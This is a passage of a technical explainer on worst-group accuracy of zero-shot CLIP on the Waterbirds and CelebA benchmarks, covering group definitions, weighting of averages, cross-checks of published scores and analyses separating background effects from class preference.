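# Worst-group accuracy of zero-shot CLIP on background and attribute correlation benchmarks

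## What is worst-group accuracy, and how is zero-shot CLIP scored on it?

Worst-group accuracy is an image classifier's accuracy on the group of test pictures where it does worst. Each group combines one class with one value of a property irrelevant to the class, such as a kind of bird with a background, or a hair colour with a gender. A classifier can label nine in ten pictures correctly overall and still fail on nearly a third of the pictures in one group, which its average accuracy hides.

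*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures, each with text that accompanied it on the internet. CLIP can sort pictures into classes without training examples for the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user describes each class in a few words, and the model assigns a picture to the class whose description matches it best. CLIP can do well on average but badly on one group of pictures when a class usually appears with a property that does not define it, as waterbirds do with water. Researchers call such a property a spurious attribute.

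Researchers still use worst-group accuracy, although the original CLIP is now an old model. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, computed it for 194 publicly available models that match pictures with text.

### The zero-shot rule

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be thought of as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. For the image encoder, or backbone, Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three Vision Transformers. In a name such as ViT-L/14, the "L" stands for "large" and the 14 is the width in pixels of the patches into which the network cuts the picture.

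CLIP was trained to match pictures with texts. Each batch contained N pictures and N texts, where N was 32,768, giving N² possible pairings, of which N were correct. Training adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N correct pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training did not use a list of classes.

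Classification reuses this matching. The user writes a prompt for each class, made up of a class name ("waterbird") and a template around it ("a photo of a ..."). Radford and colleagues suggest that template as a default because single words were rare among the training texts. The text encoder embeds each prompt once, the image encoder embeds each test picture, and the predicted class is the one with the highest cosine similarity:

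$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\ \phi_T(t_c)\big), \qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here x is the image, t_c is the prompt for class c, and φ_I and φ_T are the image and text encoders. CLIP also multiplies the similarities by a constant and converts them into probabilities, but neither step changes which class scores highest.

Both benchmarks below have only two classes, which makes the rule simpler. If v is the picture's embedding and u₁ and u₂ are the embeddings of the two prompts, all scaled to length 1, the prediction is class 1 exactly when v · (u₁ − u₂) is positive. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from the two prompts. It has no bias term, so its threshold is fixed at zero, whereas a supervised classifier would learn one from labelled examples. Anything in the picture that turns v towards one prompt's embedding counts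 in favour of that class, whether it is the bird or the lake behind it.

Some testers use several prompts per class, but the principle is the same. For the blond class, Sarridis and colleagues used the descriptors "blonde", "light blonde", "golden" and "platinum blonde".

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and gap

The usual definitions come from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each picture has a class y and a value a of the spurious attribute, and every pair (y, a) defines a group. Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. A second two-valued spurious attribute raises the number to eight, as in UrbanCars, where the car pictures vary in both the background and a second object. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to CLIP.

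If group g contains n_g test pictures, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x)=y\big],\qquad \mathrm{WGA}=\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad \mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{Avg}-\mathrm{WGA}$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The tester needs the group labels only to sort the finished predictions into groups. The classifier receives only the picture and the prompts.

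Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy on any mixture of the four groups, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies and can't fall below the smallest of them. The bound would cover, for example, a collection from a forest reserve where most waterbirds stand among trees. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact, stated for losses, to reduce the worst case over all mixtures to the worst case over single groups. The bound holds only for mixtures of the groups that the tester defined, and only if the pictures within each group stay of the same kind. A classifier with high worst-group accuracy on backgrounds may still rely on an attribute that nobody labelled.

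A group is aligned if its spurious attribute suggests the right class, as with waterbirds on water, and conflicting if it suggests the wrong one, as with waterbirds on land. The worst group is usually a conflicting one. It isn't always the smallest group, and it can differ between models.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another dataset. The birds and the pixel-level outlines used to cut them out come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which also labels each photograph by species. The scenes come from Places, which sorts pictures by type of location. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo forest or broadleaf forest.

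They labelled two sets of species as waterbirds: seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). All other species are landbirds. The label depends on this list, not on how a bird lives. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same scheme, lists kingfishers and waterthrushes as landbirds.

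In the training split, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. In the validation and test splits, half of each class has a water background and half has a land background. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a method for training classifiers without group labels, gives the resulting counts in its supplement.

| Group | Kind | Training pictures | Test pictures |
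|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | aligned | 3,498 (73.0%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Landbirds on water | conflicting | 184 (3.8%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbirds on land | conflicting | 56 (1.2%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| Waterbirds on water | aligned | 1,057 (22.0%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| Total | | 4,795 | 5,794 |

The counts match those in the other papers. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training pictures, with 56 in the smallest group, and Ranasinghe and colleagues report 5,794 test pictures.

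The even test split makes the measured accuracy for waterbirds on land more precise. If the split kept the training proportions, only about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would be on land, and each picture would change the group's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. With 642 pictures, each one changes it by 0.16 points. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the split because they composed the pictures themselves, and they note that they could not do this for their other datasets.

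The training and test splits have nearly the same mix of species, with landbirds making up 76.8% of the training pictures and 77.8% of the test pictures. But the share of conflicting pictures rises from 5% in the training split to 50% in the test split.

### The CelebA hair-colour task

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used "blond hair" as the class and "male" as the spurious attribute. The aligned groups are therefore blond women and non-blond men, and the conflicting groups are blond men and non-blond women. Blond men appear in only 1,387 (0.9%) of the 162,770 training pictures, and Sarridis and colleagues note that they are typically the worst group.

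In CelebA, the correlation between hair colour and gender occurs in the original photographs and was not created by pasting images together. Sagawa and colleagues kept the official training, validation and test split without balancing the groups.

A zero-shot prompt must describe the non-blond class in words, which needs some care. Sagawa and colleagues call this class "dark", but it contains everyone without the "blond hair" label. In *SegDebias*, a paper on a correction that segments the image, Wu and Cai (2025) used the prompt "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" for this class. Sarridis and colleagues wrote prompts for black, brown, red, grey and auburn hair, and for bald people.

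### Benchmarks for trained classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues built these tasks to study how a network picks up a shortcut from its training data. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on each training split in the standard way, which minimises the average error. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. The networks had fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, with at least 99.9% accuracy even in the worst group, so the low worst-group test accuracy came from poor generalisation from the few rare examples. Sagawa and colleagues then minimised the worst group's loss instead of the average loss and kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

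In that setting, the training counts are part of the explanation. A network trained on 1,057 examples of waterbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land can use the water as a statistical cue for the label. *Just Train Twice* (2021), another paper on training methods, accordingly refers to majority and minority groups.

Zero-shot CLIP does not use the training split, so the split's 95-to-5 ratio cannot have caused its mistakes. Its encoders are already fixed, and its classifier comes from the prompts. If CLIP labels a mallard in a bamboo forest as a landbird, the cause is what it learned from 400 million web image-text pairs or the wording of the prompts. The training split's count of 56 also doesn't show how often those web images contained a waterbird away from water. "Aligned" and "conflicting" fit better here than "majority" and "minority", which describe a dataset the zero-shot model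 has never used.

The benchmarks are still useful for zero-shot models. In the Waterbirds test split, the same kinds of bird appear evenly against both backgrounds, so a large difference in accuracy between the backgrounds must come from the background or from how the birds were pasted onto it, however the classifier was trained. The convention for average accuracy, which comes from the trained setting, fits zero-shot models less well.

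### A worked example

Ranasinghe and colleagues published all four group accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds test split. The model correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. It correctly labelled 90.5% of landbirds on water and 99.1% on land. Accuracy was therefore lower on the conflicting background, by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four figures, the 70.1% for waterbirds on land.

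These numbers are more useful for showing the arithmetic than for judging CLIP. For their own models, Ranasinghe and colleagues replaced the usual rule with one that classifies each location in the image, discards locations that match a third category called "background", and uses the names of individual species as prompts. They do not state whether the figures for OpenAI's CLIP come from this procedure. Using the usual rule with two plain prompts, Wu and Cai measured a much lower worst-group accuracy of 45.3% for CLIP's ViT-L/14.

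An average over the four groups needs weights. Counting every test picture once means weighting by the test counts:

$$\frac{2255\times 99.1+2255\times 90.5+642\times 70.1+642\times 88.3}{5794}=91.3$$

Weighting the same four accuracies by the training counts gives

$$\frac{3498\times 99.1+184\times 90.5+56\times 70.1+1057\times 88.3}{4795}=96.1$$

The predictions and the worst group are the same in both cases, but the gap is 21.2 points with the first average and 26.0 with the second.

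Sagawa and colleagues weighted average accuracy by the group proportions in the training split because they had deliberately balanced the test split. A plain mean over the test split would not estimate how a trained network performs on data like its training data, which is what average accuracy normally means. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows the same practice. The rationale is weaker for a zero-shot model, because the training split is not a sample of the data the model learned from. The reweighted average then describes accuracy on a hypothetical collection in which 95% of the birds appear against their usual background. Its main use is comparison with trained classifiers that other researchers have scored in the same way.

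The training-weighted average also barely reflects accuracy on the group that matters most, waterbirds on land. If CLIP had mislabelled every image in that group, the training-weighted average would have dropped by only 0.8 points, to 95.2%, while the test-weighted average would have dropped by 7.8 points, to 83.6%.

### Two meanings of "average accuracy"

Papers use the same name for both averages. Sagawa and colleagues use it for the training-weighted average, while Wu and Cai use it for the mean accuracy across all examples, which on the test split is weighted by the test counts.

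Readers can sometimes tell from published figures which average was used. Every group in the Waterbirds test split holds at least 11.1% of the pictures, so low accuracy on the worst group limits the test-weighted average. If worst-group accuracy is 60.0%, that average cannot exceed 95.6%, even if the classifier is perfect on the other groups. Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for their standard network, which is above this limit because they weight by the training counts.

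The same check reveals an inconsistency in Wu and Cai's comparison table. For WiSE-FT, which trains CLIP further, the table gives an average of 97.6% on Waterbirds and a worst group of 65.9%. With that worst group, the mean over all test pictures, which is how the paper defines the average, could be at most 96.2%. The 97.6% must therefore use different weights, most likely the training counts. The row for zero-shot CLIP, with an average of 84.4% and a worst group of 45.3%, is possible under either weighting. The gaps between average and worst-group accuracy in the table may therefore not all measure the same quantity.

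The difference between the two averages depends on how much the model relies on the background. Ranasinghe and colleagues also report group accuracies for a CLIP model they trained on 12 million image-text pairs and for CLIPpy, a variant they modified to preserve information about where things are in the image. The averages and gaps below are calculated from those accuracies and the counts above.

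| Accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP, 12 million pairs | CLIPpy, 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 88.3 | 80.2 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.1 | 48.1 | 74.9 |
| Landbirds on water | 90.5 | 38.8 | 80.0 |
| Landbirds on land | 99.1 | 71.7 | 84.1 |
| Average, test counts | 91.3 | 57.2 | 80.7 |
| Average, training counts | 96.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Gap, test counts (points) | 21.2 | 18.4 | 5.8 |
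| Gap, training counts (points) | 26.0 | 33.2 | 7.3 |

The two averages differ by 1.6 points for CLIPpy, whose accuracy drops by at most about four points when the background changes. They differ by almost 15 points for the CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs, whose accuracy drops by more than 32 points in each class. That CLIP model's worst group is landbirds on water, which is neither the smallest group in the training split nor the worst group for OpenAI's model.

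The choice of weights even changes which model has the larger gap on Waterbirds. OpenAI's CLIP has a larger gap than the model trained on 12 million pairs when the groups are weighted by test counts, but a smaller one when they are weighted by training counts. A Waterbirds gap is therefore ambiguous unless the weights used for its average are given. The models' worst-group accuracies, 70.1% and 38.8% respectively, do not depend on the weights. The choice should matter much less on CelebA, because its test split was not rebalanced.

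## How large is the gap on Waterbirds and CelebA?

Zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy is between 32% and 41% on Waterbirds and between 70% and 79% on CelebA, depending on the backbone. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) measured these figures as baselines for a correction method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*. They used the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird" for Waterbirds, and "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" and "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair" for CelebA. They took the models' weights from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection of CLIP models. No step involves training or chance, so running the same weights on the same prompts should give the same numbers.

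*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats these baselines and adds two models that work like CLIP: ALIGN, which Google trained on noisy text from the web, and AltCLIP, which has a multilingual text encoder. Its figures for both come from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024). All five models are older, and a later section covers newer ones such as SigLIP 2.

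| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: gap | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 68.5 | 27.1 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 5.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 83.7 | 51.8 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 80.6 | 45.3 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 11.9 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 72.0 | 21.7 | 77.2 | 81.8 | 4.6 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 90.1 | 54.3 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 2.6 |

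The CLIP rows appear in two papers but rest on a single measurement. In a row for another correction method, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give a worst-group accuracy of 69.60 and an average of 96.05, but a gap of 42.45. That gap is the difference between 26.61 and 69.06, the figures in Lu and colleagues' table. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues evidently copied the older results, so the agreement between the two papers does not confirm them. ALIGN does have a second measurement, by Lu and colleagues, who found 47.5% and 69.8%, within three points of the figures above. Other papers report quite different scores for the CLIP backbones, for reasons covered in the next section.

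On Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 has the highest average accuracy of the CLIP backbones but the lowest worst-group accuracy. It is 3.1 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on average and 3.4 points less accurate in the worst group. ALIGN and ViT-B/32 have the two lowest average accuracies in the table but the two highest worst-group accuracies.

The mix of birds in the test split helps to explain this. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the test images, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would have an average accuracy of 77.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. ViT-B/32 and ALIGN both have lower averages than that. Leaning towards "landbird" raises a model's average but makes it misclassify more waterbirds, while leaning towards "waterbird" lowers its average substantially.

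Lu and colleagues do not name the worst groups, but the group sizes show whether each one contains waterbirds or landbirds. Each waterbird group has 642 test pictures and each landbird group has 2,255, so a group's accuracy must be a whole number of pictures divided by 642 or 2,255. ResNet-50's worst group consists of waterbirds, because its accuracy of 35.36% equals 227 out of 642 and no whole number out of 2,255 gives that figure. ViT-B/32's worst group consists of landbirds, because 41.37% equals 933 out of 2,255 and cannot be obtained from 642 pictures.

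ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy of 31.93% matches both 205 correct out of 642 waterbirds and 720 correct out of 2,255 landbirds. If the average counts each test picture once, the worst group must be waterbirds, because only 720 correct in a landbird group would limit the average to 73.5%, and ViT-L/14 averages 83.7%.

### An earlier survey

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, had already tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points. Their benchmarks cover more than spurious attributes. In some, a group is a subclass, such as gibbons within the class of apes. In others, a group is the dataset that a picture came from. They give these zero-shot results for CLIP's ResNet-50:

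| Benchmark | What distinguishes the groups | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 36.6 | 92.2 | 55.6 |
| CelebA | Gender | 74.0 | 81.9 | 7.9 |
| BREEDS Living-17 | Subclass | 6.0 | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Source dataset | 39.1 | 69.9 | 30.8 |

The largest gap, 80.7 points, is on Living-17, where CLIP hardly ever recognised the members of one subclass. The gap therefore has nothing to do with background or gender, which matters when it is cited as evidence of spurious correlation. The paper's introduction attributes the 6.0% worst-group accuracy to CelebA, but its table lists 74.0% for CelebA.

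### Background effect or class preference?

Low worst-group accuracy can result from a misleading background or from a class preference, which is a tendency to favor one label whatever the background. The zero-shot rule uses a fixed threshold, and the scores of landbirds and waterbirds may not lie evenly on either side of it. If the text embedding for "landbird" happens to lie closer to bird pictures in general, CLIP will mislabel many waterbirds on either background. Comparing birds of the same class on the two backgrounds distinguishes a class preference from a background effect.

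The four accuracies needed for this comparison come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023), which tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models with OpenAI's prompt templates. ViT-L/14@336px is a ViT-L/14 that OpenAI trained further on larger images, 336 pixels wide. The last four rows are derived from the first four.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14@336px |
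|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4 | 99.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6 | 55.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| Drop for landbirds on water (points) | 48.5 | 9.1 |
| Drop for waterbirds on land (points) | 32.6 | 21.7 |
| Landbirds, mean of both backgrounds | 69.2 | 94.7 |
| Waterbirds, mean of both backgrounds | 75.3 | 44.8 |

Both models are less accurate on both classes when the background conflicts with the bird. ResNet-50 shows little bias toward either class, and its accuracy drops sharply when either kind of bird appears on the wrong background. ViT-L/14@336px, by contrast, is strongly biased toward "landbird" and mislabels 44% of waterbirds even on water, where the background favours the right answer. Without any background effect, its waterbird accuracy would presumably still be between 34% and 56%.

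Comparing percentages has a drawback, because an accuracy near 100% leaves little room for the background to show its effect. Lu and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests a way around this. They assume that the image embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If w is the direction that separates the classes, and y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, then

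$$\mathrm{Acc}_{y,a}=\Phi\!\left(y\,\frac{w^\top\mu_{y,a}}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_{y,a}\,w}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction is the group's mean score, in standard deviations from the threshold. Inverting Φ recovers this distance from a published accuracy. An accuracy of 50% puts the mean on the threshold, and 84% puts it one standard deviation to the correct side.

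The four distances d can then be split into three parts:

$$d_{y,a}=b+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,y+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\,a$$

Here a is +1 for water and −1 for land, β is the average shift from replacing a landbird with a waterbird, α is the average shift from replacing land with water, and b is the class preference. Lu and colleagues' simplified model has no b and places the classes and backgrounds symmetrically around the threshold, which would give both aligned groups the same accuracy. ViT-L/14@336px does not fit that assumption, since its accuracies on these groups are 99.3% and 55.6%.

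For ResNet-50, this calculation gives 1.5 standard deviations for the bird, 1.4 for the background and 0.1 for the preference, so the background affects the scores nearly as much as the bird does. For ViT-L/14@336px, it gives 1.7 for the bird and 0.9 for the background, but the preference is larger, at 1.0 towards "landbird".

Moving the threshold would therefore help ViT-L/14@336px far more than ResNet-50. With the threshold set so that both conflicting groups had equal accuracy, the formula predicts about 67% in those groups for ViT-L/14@336px and only 52% for ResNet-50. These estimates are rough and assume a normal distribution. They suggest that class preference causes most of the Vision Transformer's shortfall in its worst group, while the background causes most of the ResNet's.

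### Saliency maps and distances

Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a prediction. Yang and colleagues used GradCAM, which computes the map from the gradients of a class's score, and showed pictures in which the highlighted area missed the bird. Lu and colleagues used a method for Transformers and showed similar examples in which the highlighted area shifts to the background. We can't tell from hand-picked examples how often this happens.

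Yang and colleagues also measured the overlap between the maps and the box around each bird, using a form of intersection over union (IoU). They took the smaller and the larger of the map's value and the box's value at each pixel, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Their final score, the adjusted IoU, is the IoU for the correct class divided by the sum of that IoU and the largest IoU for any wrong class. With two classes, a score of 0.5 means that the map for the wrong class overlaps the box as much as the map for the right one. In the worst group, CLIP scored 0.479 with ResNet-50 and 0.551 with ViT-L/14@336px.

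These scores are compatible with reliance on the background, but they are weak evidence for it because adjusted IoU can fall sharply while accuracy improves. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 model on Waterbirds with CLIP's usual training objective, its worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 77.1%, while the adjusted IoU in the worst group fell from 0.479 to 0.128.

Distances between embeddings need similar care, because they may suggest that the background outweighs the bird when a model's classifications do not. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that for ViT-L/14, landbirds on water are closer on average to "a photo of a waterbird" than waterbirds on land are. But the closely related model that Yang and colleagues tested classified 34.0% of waterbirds on land as "waterbird", and only 9.8% of landbirds on water.

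Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measure each group's distance to a single prompt, scaled by the group's spread, whereas CLIP predicts by comparing two prompts. A group can therefore be near the "waterbird" prompt by their measure and still be nearer to "landbird" in CLIP's comparison.

### Removing the location components

Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) removed the parts of the image encoder most closely tied to location and measured accuracy on all four groups before and after.

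The method relies on the fact that a Vision Transformer's final embedding is a sum of contributions from many components. Most are attention heads, which combine information from different patches of the picture. To find the components that represent location, Balasubramanian and colleagues embedded words for places, such as "sea", "forest" and "city", and scored each component by how closely its contribution followed the full embedding along the directions of those words.

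They chose the ten components most strongly linked to location relative to bird class, then replaced each component's contribution with its mean over the dataset so that it no longer varied between images. Their CLIP model was a ViT-B/16 trained on a public set of image-text pairs drawn from LAION-2B.

| Accuracy on regenerated Waterbirds (%) | Before removal | After removal | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
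| Waterbirds on water | 92.0 | 81.4 | −10.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50.7 | 74.6 | +23.9 |
| Landbirds on water | 53.4 | 74.4 | +21.0 |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8 | 85.7 | −9.1 |
| Worst group | 50.7 | 74.4 | +23.7 |
| Mean of the four groups | 72.7 | 79.0 | +6.3 |

The pattern across groups is more informative than the rise in the worst group. After the removal, accuracy rose in the two conflicting groups and fell in the two aligned groups, as one would expect if the background had been influencing the predictions in both classes. Accuracy should have fallen in every group if the removal had simply damaged the encoder. If it had only shifted predictions from one class to the other, accuracy should have risen in both groups of one class and fallen in both groups of the other.

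The drop in accuracy from the aligned to the conflicting background shrank from 41 points in each class to 7 points for waterbirds and 11 for landbirds. In standard deviations, as above, the effect of the background fell from 1.5 to 0.3, while the effect of the bird stayed at 1.6.

Some of the scenes in the original Waterbirds already contain birds, so a landbird pasted onto a lake may share the picture with a duck. Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without such scenes and still found a background effect of 41 points, which stray birds therefore cannot explain. Because of this change, their figures are not directly comparable with those from the standard test split.

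They applied the same procedure to five other image encoders, none of which had its own text encoder. Worst-group accuracy rose for all five, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DINOv2, which started at 96.7%, to 11.1 points for DINO. Of the six models, CLIP had the lowest worst-group accuracy at the start and gained the most.

Other work on CLIP's components supports this. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) set the contributions of selected attention heads to zero to reduce spurious cues on Waterbirds. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) sorts heads into a set tied to the class and a set tied to the spurious attribute, and most heads in the class set represent bird species. This separation makes it possible to remove much of the background while keeping the bird, but it is only partial. Balasubramanian and colleagues found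 that one component often encodes several features and that many components can share one feature.

Removing the background works less reliably when the background is treated as a single direction in the embedding space. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) compares several ways of choosing that direction. When the direction came from a text such as "a photo of land", zero-shot worst-group accuracy after removal was 17.5% for a Vision Transformer and 26.6% for a ResNet. Accuracy was 57.9% and 71.3%, respectively, when the direction came from a photograph of the same kind of scene. A failed removal may therefore mean only that the chosen direction did not match how the encoder represents backgrounds.

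### Which CelebA group is worst?

Blond men are usually the worst group for trained classifiers, but they may not be for zero-shot CLIP. Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because they found that CLIP's accuracy does not drop for blond men. They did not publish the figures.

Lu and colleagues' results can also be partly checked against the group sizes. CelebA's official test split contains 9,767 non-blond women, 7,535 non-blond men, 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men. With 180 pictures, accuracy for blond men can only vary in steps of 0.56 percentage points.

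ResNet-50's worst group on CelebA is not the 180 blond men, because its worst-group accuracy of 69.69% falls between 125 correct (69.44%) and 126 correct (70.00%). The 74.0% that Zhang and Ré report for the same backbone doesn't match any count out of 180 either. ViT-L/14's 73.35% is only 0.02 points from the nearest possible value, so the case for ruling out blond men is weaker. ViT-B/32's 78.89% matches 142 out of 180, but it is also a possible accuracy for both non-blond groups.

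With all three backbones, at least three quarters of CLIP's errors on CelebA are non-blond people labelled blond. ResNet-50, for example, mislabels 18.4% of all pictures. Blond people make up 13.3% of the test split, and at most 30.3% of them are mislabelled, because that is the worst group's error rate. They therefore account for at most 4.0 of the 18.4 percentage points.

One likely reason is that the prompt "dark hair" poorly describes people with grey, red or light brown hair. A classifier that always answered "dark hair" would be right for 86.7% of the test pictures, which is more than any model in the first table.

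Blond men may still be the worst group with other prompts. Sarridis and colleagues, whose prompts named several hair colours, report that they typically are. Accuracy for this group is also imprecise because it is measured on only 180 pictures. At 79% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 points, so small differences between blond men and the next-worst group could be due to chance.

### Why is the gap smaller on CelebA?

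Part of the difference is arithmetic. If the worst group makes up a share w of the average, then

$$\mathrm{Gap}\le(1-w)\,(100-\mathrm{WGA})$$

because even perfect accuracy elsewhere cannot raise the average further. A large worst group pulls the average down with it. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50's worst group holds 11% of the test pictures, which allows a gap of up to 57 points. If its worst group on CelebA is non-blond women, who make up 49% of the test pictures, the gap cannot exceed 16 points. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, and it still differs greatly: the same CLIP backbones score between 34 and 41 points higher on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

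Zhang and Ré trained a linear classifier on the fixed embeddings of CLIP's ResNet-50, using each benchmark's own training split. Compared with zero-shot classification, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 74.0% to 11.9%, although average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.7%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 36.6% to 7.9%. Training on the unbalanced data thus led to very low worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks, but only Waterbirds had low worst-group accuracy without it. Yang and colleagues concluded that CLIP had not learned the correlation between gender and hair colour during pretraining.

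We can only guess why pretraining would teach one correlation and not the other. Gender may be a weak cue for hair colour. Although 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women, only 20% of the women in the test split are blond. If web photographs are similar, a model gains little by predicting "blond" whenever it detects a woman. Water is probably a better cue for waterbirds.

The pictures and prompts may contribute too. Hair often fills much of a portrait, while a bird may occupy only a small part of its scene. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP gave too much weight to the largest object. The word "waterbird" also names the spurious background, water, whereas neither hair-colour prompt mentions gender. The measurements above do not isolate any of these possible causes.

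These results don't rule out an influence of gender either. Lu and colleagues' correction shifts each image embedding away from the text direction for the person's labelled gender. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.4% to 84.6% for ViT-L/14, from 78.9% to 82.6% for ViT-B/32 and from 69.7% to 75.3% for ResNet-50. Shifting all images of one gender by the same amount is equivalent to giving that gender its own threshold, so the gains could come from reducing a general preference for "blonde" as well as from removing an effect of gender.

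## Why do papers report different scores for the same model?

Published worst-group accuracies for zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds range from 31.9% to 59.4%. Lu and colleagues report the lowest as a baseline, with an average accuracy of 83.7%. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which uses CLIP's predictions of the background to train more robust classifiers, reports the highest, with an average of 92.0%. The papers weight the groups differently when they average, and their zero-shot classifiers are biased towards different classes. We can calculate both differences from the published figures, but we can't determine from them whether the prompts or the checkpoint (a set of trained weights) changed the bias.

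*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) reports a worst-group accuracy between these two. The table also includes the closely related ViT-L/14@336px, which Yang and colleagues tested. Its average is calculated from their four group accuracies, weighted by the number of test images in each group.

| Paper | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Prompt | Checkpoint |
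|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 31.9 | 83.7 | "a photo of a waterbird" | From OpenCLIP |
| Yang and colleagues | 34.0 | 83.7 | OpenAI's templates | OpenAI's ViT-L/14@336px |
| Chuang and colleagues | 45.3 | 84.4 | "a photo of a [class name]", given as an example | CLIP, citing OpenAI's paper |
| Setlur and colleagues | 59.4 | 92.0 | "This is the image of a waterbird." | CLIP, citing OpenAI's paper and DataComp |

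Other papers contain fewer independent measurements than they appear to. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reprint Lu's baselines. The 45.3% and 84.4% quoted earlier as Wu and Cai's 2025 measurements match, to the decimal, the figures Chuang and colleagues published in 2023. Wu and Cai's WiSE-FT figures also match Chuang's, which came from Zhang and Ré. Wu and Cai probably copied both rows. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used the same two Waterbirds prompts as Lu and colleagues, and also found a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

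### Different averages

The effect of averaging is easiest to see with ResNet-50. Zhang and Ré report an average accuracy of 92.2% and Chuang and colleagues report 77.3%, but their worst-group accuracies are only three points apart, at 36.6% and 39.6%.

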